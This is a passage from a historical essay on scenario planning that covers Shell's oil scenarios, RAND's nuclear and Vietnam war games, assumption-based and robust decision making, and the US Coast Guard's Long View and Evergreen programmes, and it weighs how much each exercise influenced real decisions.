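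The disagreement mattered most over Iran. On a transatlantic flight in March 1976, Jefferson had a hunch that opposition to the Shah would eventually overthrow him. Only one member of the team, the energy analyst Hans DuMoulin, supported the idea. By June 1978 a scenario book included it as a possible political "accident", such as a coup in Saudi Arabia or Iran. The Shah fell in early 1979, and the price of oil eventually rose to $37 a barrel. Jefferson says at least three members of the team had made more pessimistic assessments over five years, which his colleagues either ignored or accepted late.

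Kleiner, by contrast, includes the 1979 shock among the events that scenario planning alerted the directors to in advance. The two accounts can be partly reconciled, since the June 1978 book did mention a coup, but the book came too late to be of much use and the warning was easy to miss. Jefferson is not a neutral witness either, because he is telling a story in which he was right and his famous superiors were wrong. A colleague who had been wrong about the Shah would have had less reason to write the history. A hunch on an aeroplane is also a weak argument for changing a company's plans.

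Still, Davidson, who had managed them all, supported part of his complaint, telling Jefferson in a 2011 email that the scenarios had never been a "one man show" and that Wack had not been generous with credit. The team asked Shell's managers to take unwelcome futures seriously but had trouble doing so itself when its own junior members proposed them.

### From six scenarios to two

By the 1980s, Shell's top managers were largely ignoring the scenarios. Wilkinson and Kupers have heard various explanations, including that the planners did not listen to executives' concerns and that they wrote too much about global developments and too little about energy and Shell. Andersson describes a rift in which the planners believed that the age of dependence on cheap fossil fuels was ending, while the managers still had to run an oil company.

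Some of the scenarios they neglected were good. Kleiner recounts that in 1982 Newland recited "Humpty Dumpty" to the managing directors to describe what was about to happen to OPEC. The oil price fell over the next three years. Jefferson denies that Wack and Newland deserve much credit, saying that they did not prepare soon enough for the consequences of a collapse. He points to a scenario he had issued in Shell's European organisation in November 1979, in which prices rose sharply and then fell. Either way, people at Shell had considered a price collapse several years before it happened.

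Shell may have acted on the idea once. According to the introduction to Wack's article, Shell sold its surplus oil in 1981, before the glut, while other companies were stockpiling after the outbreak of the Iran–Iraq War. This would be the clearest success in this history, because Shell went against the industry and the decision turned out well. But the introduction covers the sale in one sentence and doesn't explain who made the decision or why.

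The planners also struggled with how many scenarios to present. In the early years they wrote six or seven at a time, which Wack later thought far too many. By the mid-1970s they usually offered three, and managers took the middle one as a best guess. The 1977 scenarios, for example, were "Carter Miracle", "Convalescence" and "Relapse", which amount to a strong recovery, a slow one and a bad turn. A busy executive would naturally plan for the slow one.

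From 1989 the planners normally wrote two scenarios, so managers had no middle one to choose. The 1989 pair also differed in kind. In "Global Mercantilism" countries competed through regional blocs and managed trade, while in "Sustainable World" environmental concerns dominated politics and forced the energy industry to rebuild itself around cleaner fuels. A manager can't plan for a midpoint between those two and has to ask what each would mean for the business. Two scenarios are also easier to remember. But a pair can turn into a good future and a bad one, which Shell tried to avoid because executives learn nothing from an ideal future and don't want to think about a terrible one.

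The planners also changed how they prepared. Kees van der Heijden, who took over the team in 1988, began with long interviews to find out what worried Shell's leaders. His successor, Joseph Jaworski, spent six months on more than a hundred such interviews, each lasting three or four hours. Wilkinson and Kupers report that leaders have rarely dismissed the scenarios since then, though they have sometimes asked for rewrites. Starting with the leaders' worries makes them more likely to consider the scenarios, but it may also make the scenarios less likely to include something the leaders would never have thought to worry about.

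### Warnings to governments

Shell also used its scenarios outside the company. Wack dates the decision to warn the governments of oil-consuming countries to the September 1972 presentation, but British files show that Shell had started earlier. In the autumn of 1971, two years before the first oil shock, David Barran, the chairman of Shell's British parent company, met the prime minister, Edward Heath, and warned him of a major world energy crisis ten to twenty-five years away.

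Barran had an ally in Victor Rothschild, Shell's recently retired research director, who now ran the Central Policy Review Staff, a government think-tank that Heath had set up. The Treasury and the trade department expected oil prices to fall. Rothschild sent Heath a pessimistic briefing in November 1971, and Heath shelved it for fear of confusing ministers. In the spring of 1972, however, Heath allowed the think-tank to write its own energy report.

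The think-tank finished it in May 1973, with three scenarios in which oil rose from $2.20 a barrel to $3.75, $6 or $9. Turnbull notes that these were close to the prices that Barran, Shell's chairman, had mentioned in 1971, so Barran may have been bolder in private than his planners were on paper. He may have been drawing on Jefferson's guess of $10 to $12, since the two men were travelling and talking together at the time, though neither account makes that connection. Whitehall no longer had a consensus, and Heath called a private meeting to discuss why the think-tank and the trade department disagreed so widely.

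It did not become policy in time. Wack wrote that by 1973 his team had concluded that governments would react only after the event, and the files support this. Other departments were still objecting to the think-tank's study of energy saving when the embargo began, and the think-tank conceded in its first draft that conservation would not solve the immediate crisis. On 6 December 1973, with oil already scarce, Davidson explained Shell's scenarios in Whitehall. He recalled that the head of the civil service slept through most of the talk and that the message finally got through over lunch.

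Shell had a stake in the advice it gave. It feared that governments in both producing and consuming countries would nationalise oil or regulate the companies closely. In an internal report of May 1973, its planners suggested that consuming countries should save energy and develop other fuels, to show that they did not depend completely on OPEC. Turnbull argues that Shell wanted its customers to buy less oil to weaken the threat of nationalisation, and that its ideas helped prepare the way for the later privatisation of British energy. Because Shell's warning could be accurate and still serve its own interests, the British government had good reason to take the danger seriously but seek advice on the remedy elsewhere.

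Andersson argues more broadly that the scenarios' main role was to project futures in which international oil companies kept a lasting and virtuous place. On this reading, Shell aimed them at governments and the public as much as at its own managers. The archives contain evidence for this. Planners reflecting on the 1967 exercise saw scenarios as a way to cultivate good relations with governments, and a 1979 document discussed involving local people in planning to calm their opposition to industrial projects. Wack's and Newland's attachment to the Belle Epoque, in which multinational companies flourished, also fits.

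Andersson goes too far, though, in concluding that all the scenario sets from 1967 on contrasted a harmonious world of markets with a chaotic one run by states. The 1989 pair does not divide that way. In the 2013 pair, strong governments moderate greenhouse gas emissions in "Mountains", while market forces bring dramatic climate change in "Oceans". The documents show what the planners intended more clearly than what their readers came to believe. The scenarios could also persuade people outside the company while helping those inside it learn. When Jefferson and a colleague took the scenarios to the US Federal Energy Agency in March 1975, officials gathered nearly 250 people within about four hours to hear them. Shell gained influence from that visit, and the officials may have learned from it.

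### How much credit the scenarios deserve

Other oil companies also saw the danger. BP foresaw in a 1967 study that OPEC might restrict supply, and it also warned the Heath government. Others gave similar warnings. Kleiner writes that everybody in the industry knew the old arrangements were about to collapse but nobody was prepared to do anything. If so, Shell's scenarios deserve little credit for discovering the danger, and the case for them has to rest on what Shell did with the knowledge.

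Kleiner's evidence is that *Forbes* had called Shell the "Ugly Sister" of the big oil companies for its weak finances in the late 1960s, and that it later became one of the industry's two leaders. The other was Exxon, whose rise he does not attribute to scenarios. Turnbull links Shell's share in the 1971 discovery of the Brent oil field in the North Sea to the company's diversification after Newland's early warnings, but finding oil depended on geology, luck and a partner, Exxon's British affiliate. One company's rise is weak evidence for scenario planning because it could have had many other causes. Studies that compare many companies can better settle the question.

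In the dissertation *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, Fosbrook (2017) is sceptical of the whole legend and argues that scenarios gained their legitimacy through an industry of "thought leaders" that grew up in the late twentieth century. According to Turnbull, Fosbrook doubts that the scenarios affected Shell's operations and attributes Wack's reputation to later self-promotion and to the publicity skills of Kleiner and of Napier Collyns, Wack's former colleague. Turnbull welcomes this scepticism but answers that Wack's papers show some influence on the company, and that government archives show an indirect influence on Heath's response to the crisis. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Wack could have had a modest effect at the time and an inflated reputation afterwards.

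Shell's own people have generally claimed more for the scenarios. Jeremy Bentham, who led the scenario team from 2006, told EarthSky that they had helped the company understand the oil price problems of the 1970s in advance and make good decisions. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) credits them with a particularly important role in anticipating shifts in the world's mix of energy sources. The record of the 1970s is uneven on that point. In January 1976 the planners expected nuclear power to approach half of all electricity by 1990, though they also included a "nuclear disappointment" case. A year later they picked solar panels as the source most likely to challenge coal and nuclear power, expecting costs to fall steeply but no major impact before the first decades of the twenty-first century. That was an excellent forecast, but Jefferson does not report any large investment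 that followed from it.

Wilkinson and Kupers provide the most telling evidence, because they believe in scenario planning and still found "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating developments better than other companies. Both worked at Shell, one of them on the scenario team, and they interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the scenario work. They judged that the scenarios for particular projects and countries led directly to better decisions, while the famous global ones helped only indirectly.

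There is strong evidence that the scenarios put a different future before Shell's directors, and reasonable evidence that they restrained investment after 1973. The evidence that they prepared the company for the first shock is thinner, and most of it comes from Wack, who ran them. According to Kleiner, by the time Wack left Shell in 1982 he had concluded that scenario planning was not nearly effective enough by itself at changing managers' mental maps. He spent his last year there travelling the world in search of something better and returned with a diagram of "the gentle art of reperceiving". Shell built workshops around it, but they didn't last.

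## Scenarios and war games at RAND

Herman Kahn, with whom Shell's planners first looked ahead to 2000, had learned to write scenarios at RAND in the 1950s, where his subject was nuclear war. RAND worked mainly for the US Air Force, whose bomber command planned to answer a Soviet attack by launching nearly everything it had. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), an archival history of RAND's games, Kahn once told the command's officers that they had no war plans, only "war-gasms". Much of the public also imagined only one kind of nuclear war, which would end civilisation and so left nothing to plan.

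### Making nuclear war discussable

Kahn took the word "scenario" from the film industry at the suggestion of Leo Rosten, a screenwriter who worked with RAND. His scenarios described how a war might begin, what each side would attack, when one of them might stop and how the survivors would live. Writing this out forced him to answer questions he could have skipped in an abstract discussion. One was whether the president would attack Moscow, knowing that New York would be next, if Soviet bombers destroyed American airfields but spared the cities.

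In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Kahn set out a range of outcomes for the United States, from 2 million dead and an economy that recovers in a year to 160 million dead and a recovery that takes a century. He called them tragic but distinguishable. If they differ, a government can save lives through its decisions about shelters, stockpiles and targets. He also described a Doomsday Machine, a device that would destroy humanity automatically if the enemy attacked. Linda Hall Library's *Herman Kahn* (2022) explains that the machine could stay at home because it didn't have to be delivered to a target. Kahn used it to test the belief that a more terrible threat is always a better deterrent. People who believed this should have wanted the machine, but hardly anyone did.

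A detailed war scenario can still be wrong. Kahn thought that most survivors could go on to lead "happy" and "normal" lives, a phrase that Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* recalls with some distance. His estimates left out the possibility, which scientists raised in 1983, that smoke from burning cities would cool the climate and ruin harvests. The scholar Carol Cohn, who spent time among nuclear strategists in the mid-1980s, objected to their language. She found likeable people calmly discussing millions of deaths in euphemisms, and treating people as amateurs if they brought up the human suffering. Kahn had weakened the belief that planning was pointless, but his vocabulary could also make a nuclear war sound more manageable than it would be.

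### A game with almost no rules

Some of Kahn's colleagues used games to try to find out how leaders would behave in a crisis. RAND's mathematicians built the first "Cold War Game" in 1954. They wanted results that others could reproduce, so they fixed the rules in advance. Between them, the players ran 19 countries, each with an economy of five commodities. A table listed three levels of damage from a hydrogen bomb. At the highest, the target lost 60% of its capital, 40% of its population and 30% of its forces. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, compared the human player to an analogue computer that turns inputs into decisions. In one round the United States and the Soviet Union began by using hydrogen bombs, and the player running an invented Middle East then occupied both countries.

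RAND's social scientists thought the design was absurd and made their own game. Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier led the work and played the game with colleagues four times between February 1955 and April 1956. The last round took nearly all the working time of 13 people, including three senior American diplomats, for a month.

Specialists on each region formed teams to play the American, Soviet and West European governments. The designers set the later rounds slightly in the future so that current news would not interfere. A team could make any move its government might reasonably make with its actual weapons. It gave the move secretly to the referees, who decided whether the other teams learned all of it, part of it or a false version. A "Committee on Nature" added events outside any government's control, such as a famine, a riot or the death of a leader. The teams then argued about what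 had happened and moved again. The Soviet and European teams had to do what they thought their real governments would do, while the American team could try any strategy.

Nobody used nuclear weapons in any of the four rounds. In one, the Soviet team modernised its forces while conducting a peaceful foreign policy, and the European players began to doubt that they should spend more on defence. W. Phillips Davison, a RAND social scientist, noticed that players who had demanded bold policies in print became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised. When he later ran a version of the game at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a student who was a firm Democrat said he sympathised with the Republican secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, for the first time.

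*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes the restraint to realism, which made the players feel the weight of their decisions. Later games give this some support. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied 26 political-military games from 1958 to 1972 and found that players used nuclear weapons in only two. In one survey of players at MIT, about 65% reported "extreme" or "intense" emotional involvement. But the RAND comparison covers a few rounds of two very different games, and the rules may explain much of the result. A Soviet team that had to act as Moscow would have in 1955 was unlikely to start a nuclear war, because Moscow did not start one. Pauly also found that the players who held back usually mentioned deterrence, practicality or reputation, and rarely morality.

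Goldhamer and Speier, who invented the game, made modest claims for it. Their *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (1959) lists its benefits as education, finding problems for research and testing strategies before they are used. Elsewhere Goldhamer said he did not expect the game to test strategies quickly or efficiently. Even so, Washington soon used games of this kind to test a strategy.

### The Sigma games on Vietnam

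By early 1964 the government of South Vietnam was losing to a communist insurgency that North Vietnam supported. Walt Rostow, who headed policy planning at the State Department, argued that the United States could stop the insurgency by threatening to bomb the North's factories, because Ho Chi Minh, the North's leader, now had "an industrial complex to protect". Robert Johnson, a State Department official, led a small group of intelligence officers who examined the idea in about two weeks and rejected it. In their report of 19 March, they judged that the North wanted control of all Vietnam more than it wanted its factories, and that it would answer American escalation with its own.

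The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, had a Joint War Games Agency that ran games in a style that had spread from RAND through MIT. Its Sigma series on Southeast Asia ran from 1962 to 1967. The agency's *Sigma I-64 Final Report* covers a game run from 6 to 9 April 1964 with three teams of about 15 people. Blue played the United States, Red played North Vietnam, and Control did the work that RAND had divided between the referees and Nature. The players were mostly mid-ranking officers and their civilian equivalents.

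Blue bombed the North. Red endured the bombing and sent more troops south, and the situation in the South got worse. In the end Blue could either widen the war and risk China joining it, or back down and lose credibility. Harold Ford, an intelligence officer who took part, recalls in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam* that on the last day General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, furiously claimed that the game was rigged.

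LeMay had found a real weakness. Control had to decide what the simulated bombing achieved, so a player who distrusted its judgement had no reason to accept the result. Ford and a colleague from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) made the opposite criticism in a memo to the agency's director, John McCone. They wrote that players had too readily assumed that bombing would weaken an insurgency whose main strength was in the South. They also thought the players had badly underestimated public and foreign opposition. Ford knew of no response to the memo.

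The second game, SIGMA II-64, took place that September with more senior players, including McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser; General Earle Wheeler, the new chairman of the Joint Chiefs; Cyrus Vance, the deputy defence secretary; and LeMay. It ended in another stalemate. In the game, the officer playing the president sent Marines to South Vietnam on 26 February 1965. President Johnson sent them ten days later, on 8 March, when American aircraft were already bombing the North. The Sigma players also concluded that the war might need 500,000 American troops. The Hoover Institution, which holds documents from the games, notes that the real total reached that level by the end of 1967.

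The game's prediction that the bombing would fail is more impressive than its prediction of the Marine landing, because it contradicted what many of the players believed. Some of the players were also making the policy, which makes the landing prediction less impressive than it looks.

Historians and participants disagree about how much influence the games had. Schneider and Ganz (2024) say in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* that the games reduced both McCone's and Under Secretary of State George Ball's confidence in bombing. The evidence is good for Ball, who asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk why the government was considering air attacks when a recent game had shown that they would not work. It is weaker for McCone. According to Ford, he argued in late 1964 and early 1965 that any bombing should be sudden and heavy, which is a different objection from Ball's.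 A former assistant recalled that McCone hated war games and attended only one session of SIGMA II.

It is also unclear whether the warnings reached the president. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results got past Robert McNamara, the defence secretary. Kempster (1985) reports in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* that Robert Johnson thought the president had probably read his group's findings. However, the newspaper article places the exercise in the late summer of 1964, months after the group had reported, and Ford says that officials guarded the report closely and that its impact was "nil". In November the president's advisers discussed bombing options with him without mentioning that their own intelligence panel doubted bombing would work.

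So the games showed several powerful people a different possible future and persuaded at least one of them, but they are not known to have changed any decision. LeMay, Bundy and McNamara all attacked the games as useless or biased. McNamara thought the method gave too much weight to emotion and too little to rational calculation of damage, which is close to what RAND's mathematicians might have said of Goldhamer's game.

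A better explanation is that the decision did not depend on the belief that the games challenged. Robert Johnson admitted that his group could not suggest another strategy that would prevent a communist victory. At a Hoover panel in 2024, the historian Mark Moyar said that President Johnson expected the war to be awful but thought the alternative was worse, because the rest of Asia would fall in turn. A president who believes this may go on bombing even if he expects it to fail. The CIA's senior analysts disputed this belief about Asia in June 1964, writing that other countries in the region would probably not fall quickly. By then the belief had been official policy for nearly three months. A game about what would happen if the United States left might have been more useful than two games about bombing.

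### The Year 2000 and its standard world

Kahn had left RAND by this time and helped to found the Hudson Institute, another research organisation. In 1967 he and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*. A biographer of Kahn, quoted by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, called the book "the fundamental text" of futurology.

Kahn and Wiener started from trends that had continued for a long time, such as rising wealth, the spread of industry, the growth of scientific knowledge and movement to cities. They projected these to 2000, leaving out any event that would startle someone who understood the trends. The result, which they called the "standard world", is the best-known early example of a surprise-free scenario. They then wrote eight "canonical variations" in which countries cooperated more than in the standard world, turned inward, or fell into greater disorder.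 They knew the standard world was unlikely to happen as written, and remarked that a third of a century without surprises would itself be very surprising.

The method was supposed to produce alternatives, but Kahn and Wiener defined each variation by how it differed from the standard world. All eight therefore inherited most of its assumptions, such as the Soviet Union still being one of the two superpowers. A reader who wanted a single picture of 2000 could take the standard world and treat the rest as minor, much as Shell's managers took the middle scenario of three. The book also listed 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered "very likely" by the end of the century, and it offered no variations on that list.

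Because it was a list of forecasts, people could score it. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight reviewers judged each item and found that fewer than half had happened by 2000. Events described as "very likely" should happen much more often than that. About 80% of the forecasts for computers and communications were right, but in every other field fewer than half were. Albright attributes the difference to computing getting steadily cheaper, which let more people experiment with it and so kept the trend going.

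*The Future Is Not What It Used to Be* (1998), an essay by the economist John Kay, describes the same pattern. The Hudson Institute assumed that materials, transport and medicine would keep changing at their postwar pace, and in each case it expected far more change than happened. We still do not mine the oceans or live in undersea colonies. Fully automated shops were possible by then, but customers did not want them. Schoemaker's three errors of judgement lead people to expect too little change, but Kahn and Wiener mostly expected too much, so an exercise that only pushes people to imagine more change would have made their list worse. They needed to ask which trends would continue and what might stop them.

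### Starting from the plan instead

Around 1990 James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army. It needs no standard world because it starts from a plan that already exists. Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, writes that the method is not driven by how likely the plan is to succeed, but by the need to face the uncertainties around it honestly. It has five steps, which the council in the port town could apply to its plan for a large new school:

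1. List the assumptions in the plan. One is that the shipyard will keep hiring.
2. Find the assumptions that are both "load-bearing" and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if the plan would have to change without it, and vulnerable if a plausible event could break it. The shipyard assumption is both.
3. Choose signposts, which are events that would warn the council that the assumption is weakening. A shrinking order book is one, and the council could make it a trigger.
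4. Take shaping actions that make the assumption more likely to hold, such as lobbying the government to give the yard its next order.
5. Take hedging actions that prepare for its failure, such as building half the school and keeping the rest of the land.

The fourth step improves on ordinary scenario planning, which tends to treat the outside world as something the planner can't influence. The method also keeps discussion on assumptions that matter to the decision, which keeps a team from spending a month writing an interesting scenario that has no bearing on the school.

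However, planners can only list assumptions that they notice, and they still have to act on the list. Rostow's plan had a load-bearing assumption that the North valued its factories more than victory. Robert Johnson's group identified it, explained why it was probably false and described what would follow if it was. The group did the second step well, a quarter of a century before Dewar described it, but the bombing still went ahead.

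### Searching for the futures where a plan fails

RAND's next approach was robust decision making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Planners use a computer to generate thousands of futures, rather than the four a scenario team writes, and look for those in which a plan fails.

The planners first agree on the uncertainties they face, the actions available to them, a computer model linking actions to results, and the measures of success. They then run one plan through the model under every combination of uncertain conditions and mark each future where it misses the target. An algorithm searches for a simple description of what the failures have in common. The planners have a scenario only at this stage, and it matters to the plan because it describes conditions under which the plan fails.

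Two fractions measure how good the description is. Coverage is the share of all failures that it includes. Density is the share of the futures it includes that are failures. Suppose the council runs its large school through 1,000 futures and the school is half empty in 200 of them. "The yard closes within five years and no rail line opens" fits 180 futures, 150 of which are failures. Its coverage is 150/200, or 75%, and its density is 150/180, or about 83%. Adding conditions usually raises density but lowers coverage, so the planners have to balance the two.

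They then change the plan to deal with the failures and run it again. The new plan will usually cost more in the futures where the old one succeeded, so the last step is to ask how likely the bad conditions would have to be to justify it, as with the council's 13% threshold for Quiet Town. People return to probability at this stage, when they know what they need it for, and they only have to agree on whether the chance is above or below the threshold.

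The thousands of futures do not provide that probability. If a plan fails in 200 of 1,000 runs, its chance of failure is 20% only if the runs are equally likely, and nobody selected them to be equally likely. A computer model also contains only what its builders put in. A 1970 model of oil supply that treated producing governments as passive suppliers would have produced thousands of futures, none of which included an embargo.

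### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to nearly 40 million people in seven American states, which share it under rules written when the river carried more water. RAND's *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (2012) describes a nearly three-year study in which the states and the federal Bureau of Reclamation examined the next 50 years. RAND joined the team in the last year and helped it apply robust decision making.

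The team combined 1,959 possible sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of rules for operating the reservoirs, which made 23,508 futures. The flow sequences came from measurements since 1906, tree rings that record much older droughts, and climate models. In the middle of the range, demand exceeded supply by 3.2 million acre-feet (about 3.9 billion cubic metres) a year by 2060, roughly a fifth of the river's historical flow.

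The search for failures produced a more useful result. The team wanted to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the largest reservoir, above 1,000 feet. The lake was likely to fall below that level if the river averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year over the long run and had an eight-year stretch averaging less than 13 million. These conditions were plausible because the river had averaged about 15 million in the twentieth century and about 19% less, or a little over 12 million, between 2000 and 2014. A planner who expected the old average to return could see from these figures that the plan was already at risk.

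The team then tested four packages of measures, such as conservation, reuse of waste water and desalination, and added each measure only when signposts showed a need for it. All four reduced the number of failures, but none eliminated them.

The 2012 study changed how the Bureau works. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) dates the Bureau's interest in these methods to that study and recommends them for developing future operating rules. The study's effect on the river is harder to find. In 2019 the states agreed to deeper cuts in the water they take as Lake Mead falls past set levels, but they had already accepted a milder version of this arrangement in 2007, before RAND was involved. In July 2022 the lake fell to about 1,040 feet, its lowest level since it first filled in the 1930s, and the 2022 article still calls the length and severity of the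 drought "unexpected". The states knew in 2012 which conditions would make the system fail, but they did not agree on who should give up enough water to prevent it, and simulating more futures could not settle that disagreement.

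## Scenarios at the US Coast Guard and at NASA's Johnson Space Center

Planners at Shell and RAND often failed to turn a persuasive scenario into a decision. The US Coast Guard had the same trouble, but it has repeated its scenario exercise roughly every four years since 1998, changing the method as it went. Its record gives some idea of whether repeating the exercise helps. NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston, which trains astronauts and runs their missions, wrote a set of scenarios in 2005. Its leaders rejected them the next year, but one of the ideas spread anyway.

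### Long View

The Coast Guard, a branch of the armed forces, rescues sailors, inspects ships and intercepts smugglers. It traditionally rewarded people for reacting well to emergencies. By the late 1990s its leaders worried that nobody was thinking about the longer term, and in 1998 they started Project Long View. The U.S. Coast Guard (2013) calls the project "counter-cultural" in its history, *Creating and Sustaining Strategic Intent*.

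Coast Guard staff and a consultancy, the Futures Strategy Group, wrote five "worlds" set in 2020. Unlike the council in the port town, they did not start from one decision. *Project Evergreen's Long-Range Strategic Planning* (Dufresne and Thomas, 2014) explains that the service knew it had neither all the answers about the future nor all the questions, so the worlds had to be broad enough to test every mission at once. Joseph Dufresne, a Coast Guard commander, ran a later round of the programme, and Charles Thomas is a founder of the consultancy.

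Each workshop group took one world and worked out the best strategies for it. The groups then shared their strategies, and each judged whether the others' would be useful, or at least harmless, in its own world. Strategies that passed in every world counted as robust. The council wrote its plans first and then tested them in four futures, but here a team invented plans for each future. Having to succeed in an unwelcome future gives a team a reason to take it seriously.

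The best-known strategy to come out of the Long View exercise was maritime domain awareness, or knowing what ships, cargo and people are on the waters around the country, largely by getting agencies to share information. It proved useful in a range of scenarios, especially those with a terrorist threat. The Coast Guard traces the idea to the Hart-Rudman Commission, a government panel on national security that had raised the value of information sharing in 1998. The Long View teams developed and tested an existing idea, as Shell's planners had with the oil shock.

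### September 2001

A year after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Coast Guard reviewed Long View. The evaluators found that several of the five scenarios had described serious terrorist threats on American soil, but none had centred on a long period of terrorism or war, so participants had treated the subject "somewhat academically". They also judged that the Long View strategies would have left the service better prepared if it had carried them out decisively. But the scenarios had changed little. Long View's planners had not connected the strategies to the budget, so most offices had no reason to act on them.

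In the late 1990s, while some Coast Guard officers were imagining terrorism at home, others were planning a fleet for the future they expected. Their programme, Deepwater, was meant to replace the service's ageing ships and aircraft. According to *The Coast Guard* (2022), a critique from the Washington think-tank CNAS, the planners assumed a workload that left out many port-security duties. In 2002 the Coast Guard asked RAND to check the plan, and RAND found that the fleet would meet only about 60% of the needs estimated after the September 11 attacks and would fall short of the original needs as well. Dufresne and Thomas write that scenarios cannot show what the next ship should look like but can reveal a lot about the missions it will face, which Deepwater's planners had got wrong. Mansharamani (2003), in *The Deepwater Program*, attributes the decision to undertake the programme to bureaucratic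 politics and status.

After the attacks, the Coast Guard organised much of its work around maritime domain awareness, a concept the Navy and the Director of National Intelligence later adopted. Long View probably had little influence on that decision, because the attacks would have made any coast guard want to know what was approaching. Long View more plausibly saved time, since the service already had a worked-out concept when it needed one.

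### Evergreen

The review team recommended new scenarios and wider use of them. The Coast Guard renamed the effort Project Evergreen and turned it into a four-year cycle.

| Round | Began | Scenarios | Product | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long View | 1998 | Five worlds of 2020 | Strategies, including maritime domain awareness | Uneven |
| Evergreen I | 2003 | Five new ones | 11 strategies | Little immediate effect, more later |
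| Evergreen II | 2006–07 | Five, adapted from a set for 15 federal agencies | 13 strategies, condensed from 60 drafts | Support from senior leaders |
| Evergreen III | 2009 | Five, which leaders picked from 16 | A list of needs instead of strategies | Used in workshops on particular problems |

One senior officer admitted that in the first Evergreen round the service "didn't quite have the courage" to trust its own judgement. The second round was received more warmly, partly because many admirals had attended an earlier workshop. The Coast Guard promotes from within, so a junior officer who spends a week working through an imagined future may be running the service twenty years later. Leaders had also grown tired of reacting to one emergency after another, according to the Coast Guard's history, which mentions years of strain after 2001 and Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

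For the third round, the planners combined four critical uncertainties instead of the usual two. The American economy could be strong or weak, disruptions familiar or new, the federal government's role large or small, and movement around the world easy or hindered. Of the 16 possible combinations, leaders chose five for the planners to write up at about 25 pages each. One of them, "Dude, Where's My Sovereignty?", described a country with a gridlocked Congress and an economy that rarely grew by more than 2% a year, in which the states had taken over many federal jobs.

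Evergreen III also stopped producing strategies. Dufresne and Thomas report that a strategy given to an office with a full workload was often "dead on arrival". The people in the workshop often could not carry it out themselves, and broad strategies had little bearing on the narrow technical questions in the budget. The planners therefore began to list the needs that the service would have to meet across the scenarios, and left the solutions to the offices responsible. The Miami district used this material in a workshop on Cuba that worked through two scenarios for the region. Participants identified a need for autonomous vehicles, officers who specialised in foreign affairs, and ships and aircraft that could stay on the scene longer.

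Officials interviewed for *Foresight in the Federal Government* said the programme had two full-time staff and cost $500,000 to $750,000 a year. That is less than 0.01 percent of the Coast Guard's annual budget, which CNAS puts at roughly $12 billion. The officials also said that each cycle ends shortly before a new Commandant, the head of the Coast Guard, takes office. New Commandants issue a strategic plan within a few months, so the report reaches them while they are still deciding what to do.

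Evergreen is still running, and in 2024 it gathered more than 120 experts to consider scenarios set in the 2040s, according to the U.S. Coast Guard. In a recent scenario in U.S. Coast Guard Proceedings, the service is in the same department as the Army and Navy, and AI in the media and workplaces contributes to a national mental health crisis that affects Coast Guard staff.

### What Scoblic found

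The main independent study of Evergreen is by J. Peter Scoblic, a strategy researcher who has also argued, with the forecasting expert Philip Tetlock, for combining scenarios with forecasts. Scoblic (2020), in *Learning from the Future*, starts from the idea that managers facing something new reason by analogy with their own past. When that past contains nothing similar, they are liable to settle too early on one expectation. Imagined futures, which Herman Kahn called "ersatz experience", give them more to compare with.

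Scoblic found that the Coast Guard's exercises gave leaders a structure for thinking about the long term and led them to think about it more. The exercises also prompted action in the present. *Strategic Foresight in U.S. Agencies*, Scoblic's report for the think-tank New America, adds that even sceptics of the exercises believed they had value.

Testimony from sceptics gives some protection against a one-sided account by enthusiasts. Scoblic also contrasts foresight programmes with ordinary strategic planning, especially in the foreign policy agencies, which write a great deal of "strategy" but rarely base it on foresight. Neither the testimony nor the comparison can isolate Evergreen's effect. The foreign policy agencies differ from the Coast Guard in too many ways, and a qualitative study of one organisation can't establish what it would have done without the exercises. The causation may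 also run partly the other way. Leaders started Long View because they already worried about the long term, and they had hired another institute to develop scenarios as early as 1992. An organisation may keep such a programme going for two decades because its leaders already care about the future.

Scoblic's claim that the exercises changed how people think is easier to believe than the claim that they changed strategy. The Coast Guard's own history is often vague about their effect on strategy, saying for example that several personnel reforms were "aligned with or even influenced by" Long View. It is more definite about the service's 2007 maritime strategy, much of which it attributes to Evergreen I. It also credits Evergreen I with ideas in the Commandant's orders of May 2006, such as a new group of units that could deploy quickly. But those orders came less than a year after Katrina,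 which had given the service separate reasons to want such units.

Outsiders have been more critical. RAND researchers concluded in 2020 that none of the documents the Coast Guard uses in budgeting had a "robust connection" with Evergreen's work. A CNAS author agreed, scoring eight Coast Guard strategy documents against 15 signs of strategic thinking. None scored above 3, while the Marine Corps commandant's planning guidance scored 15. This test was harsh, since one person designed and applied it and chose the Marines because they had recently transformed themselves. It also compared documents on single topics, such as illegal fishing, with a plan for a whole service. But RAND's conclusion does not depend on the scores, and it matches what Dufresne and Thomas reported from inside the programme.

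The Arctic is a common example of Evergreen's influence. Government Executive's *Federal Foresight Community of Interest Turns Five* (2019) reports that the Coast Guard put more emphasis on preparing for Arctic missions in 2005, after its foresight work suggested that melting ice would open new shipping routes. The National Academy of Public Administration also credits Evergreen with affecting where the service deployed its Arctic resources. Evergreen may have drawn attention to the region early, but the Coast Guard's Arctic strategy dates from 2013, and in 2016 Congress's auditors found that the service could not tell whether its work there was achieving anything. CNAS reports that it still could not in 2022.

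### Johnson Space Center

Johnson's leaders had always planned around where the president of the day wanted to send astronauts. In 2005 a new director asked for a twenty-year strategy that allowed for a changing environment. NASA's Advanced Planning Office picked a team of "remarkable thinkers", deliberately from outside the leadership. Chermack and colleagues summarise what happened next from a study by González and Heracleous (2026).

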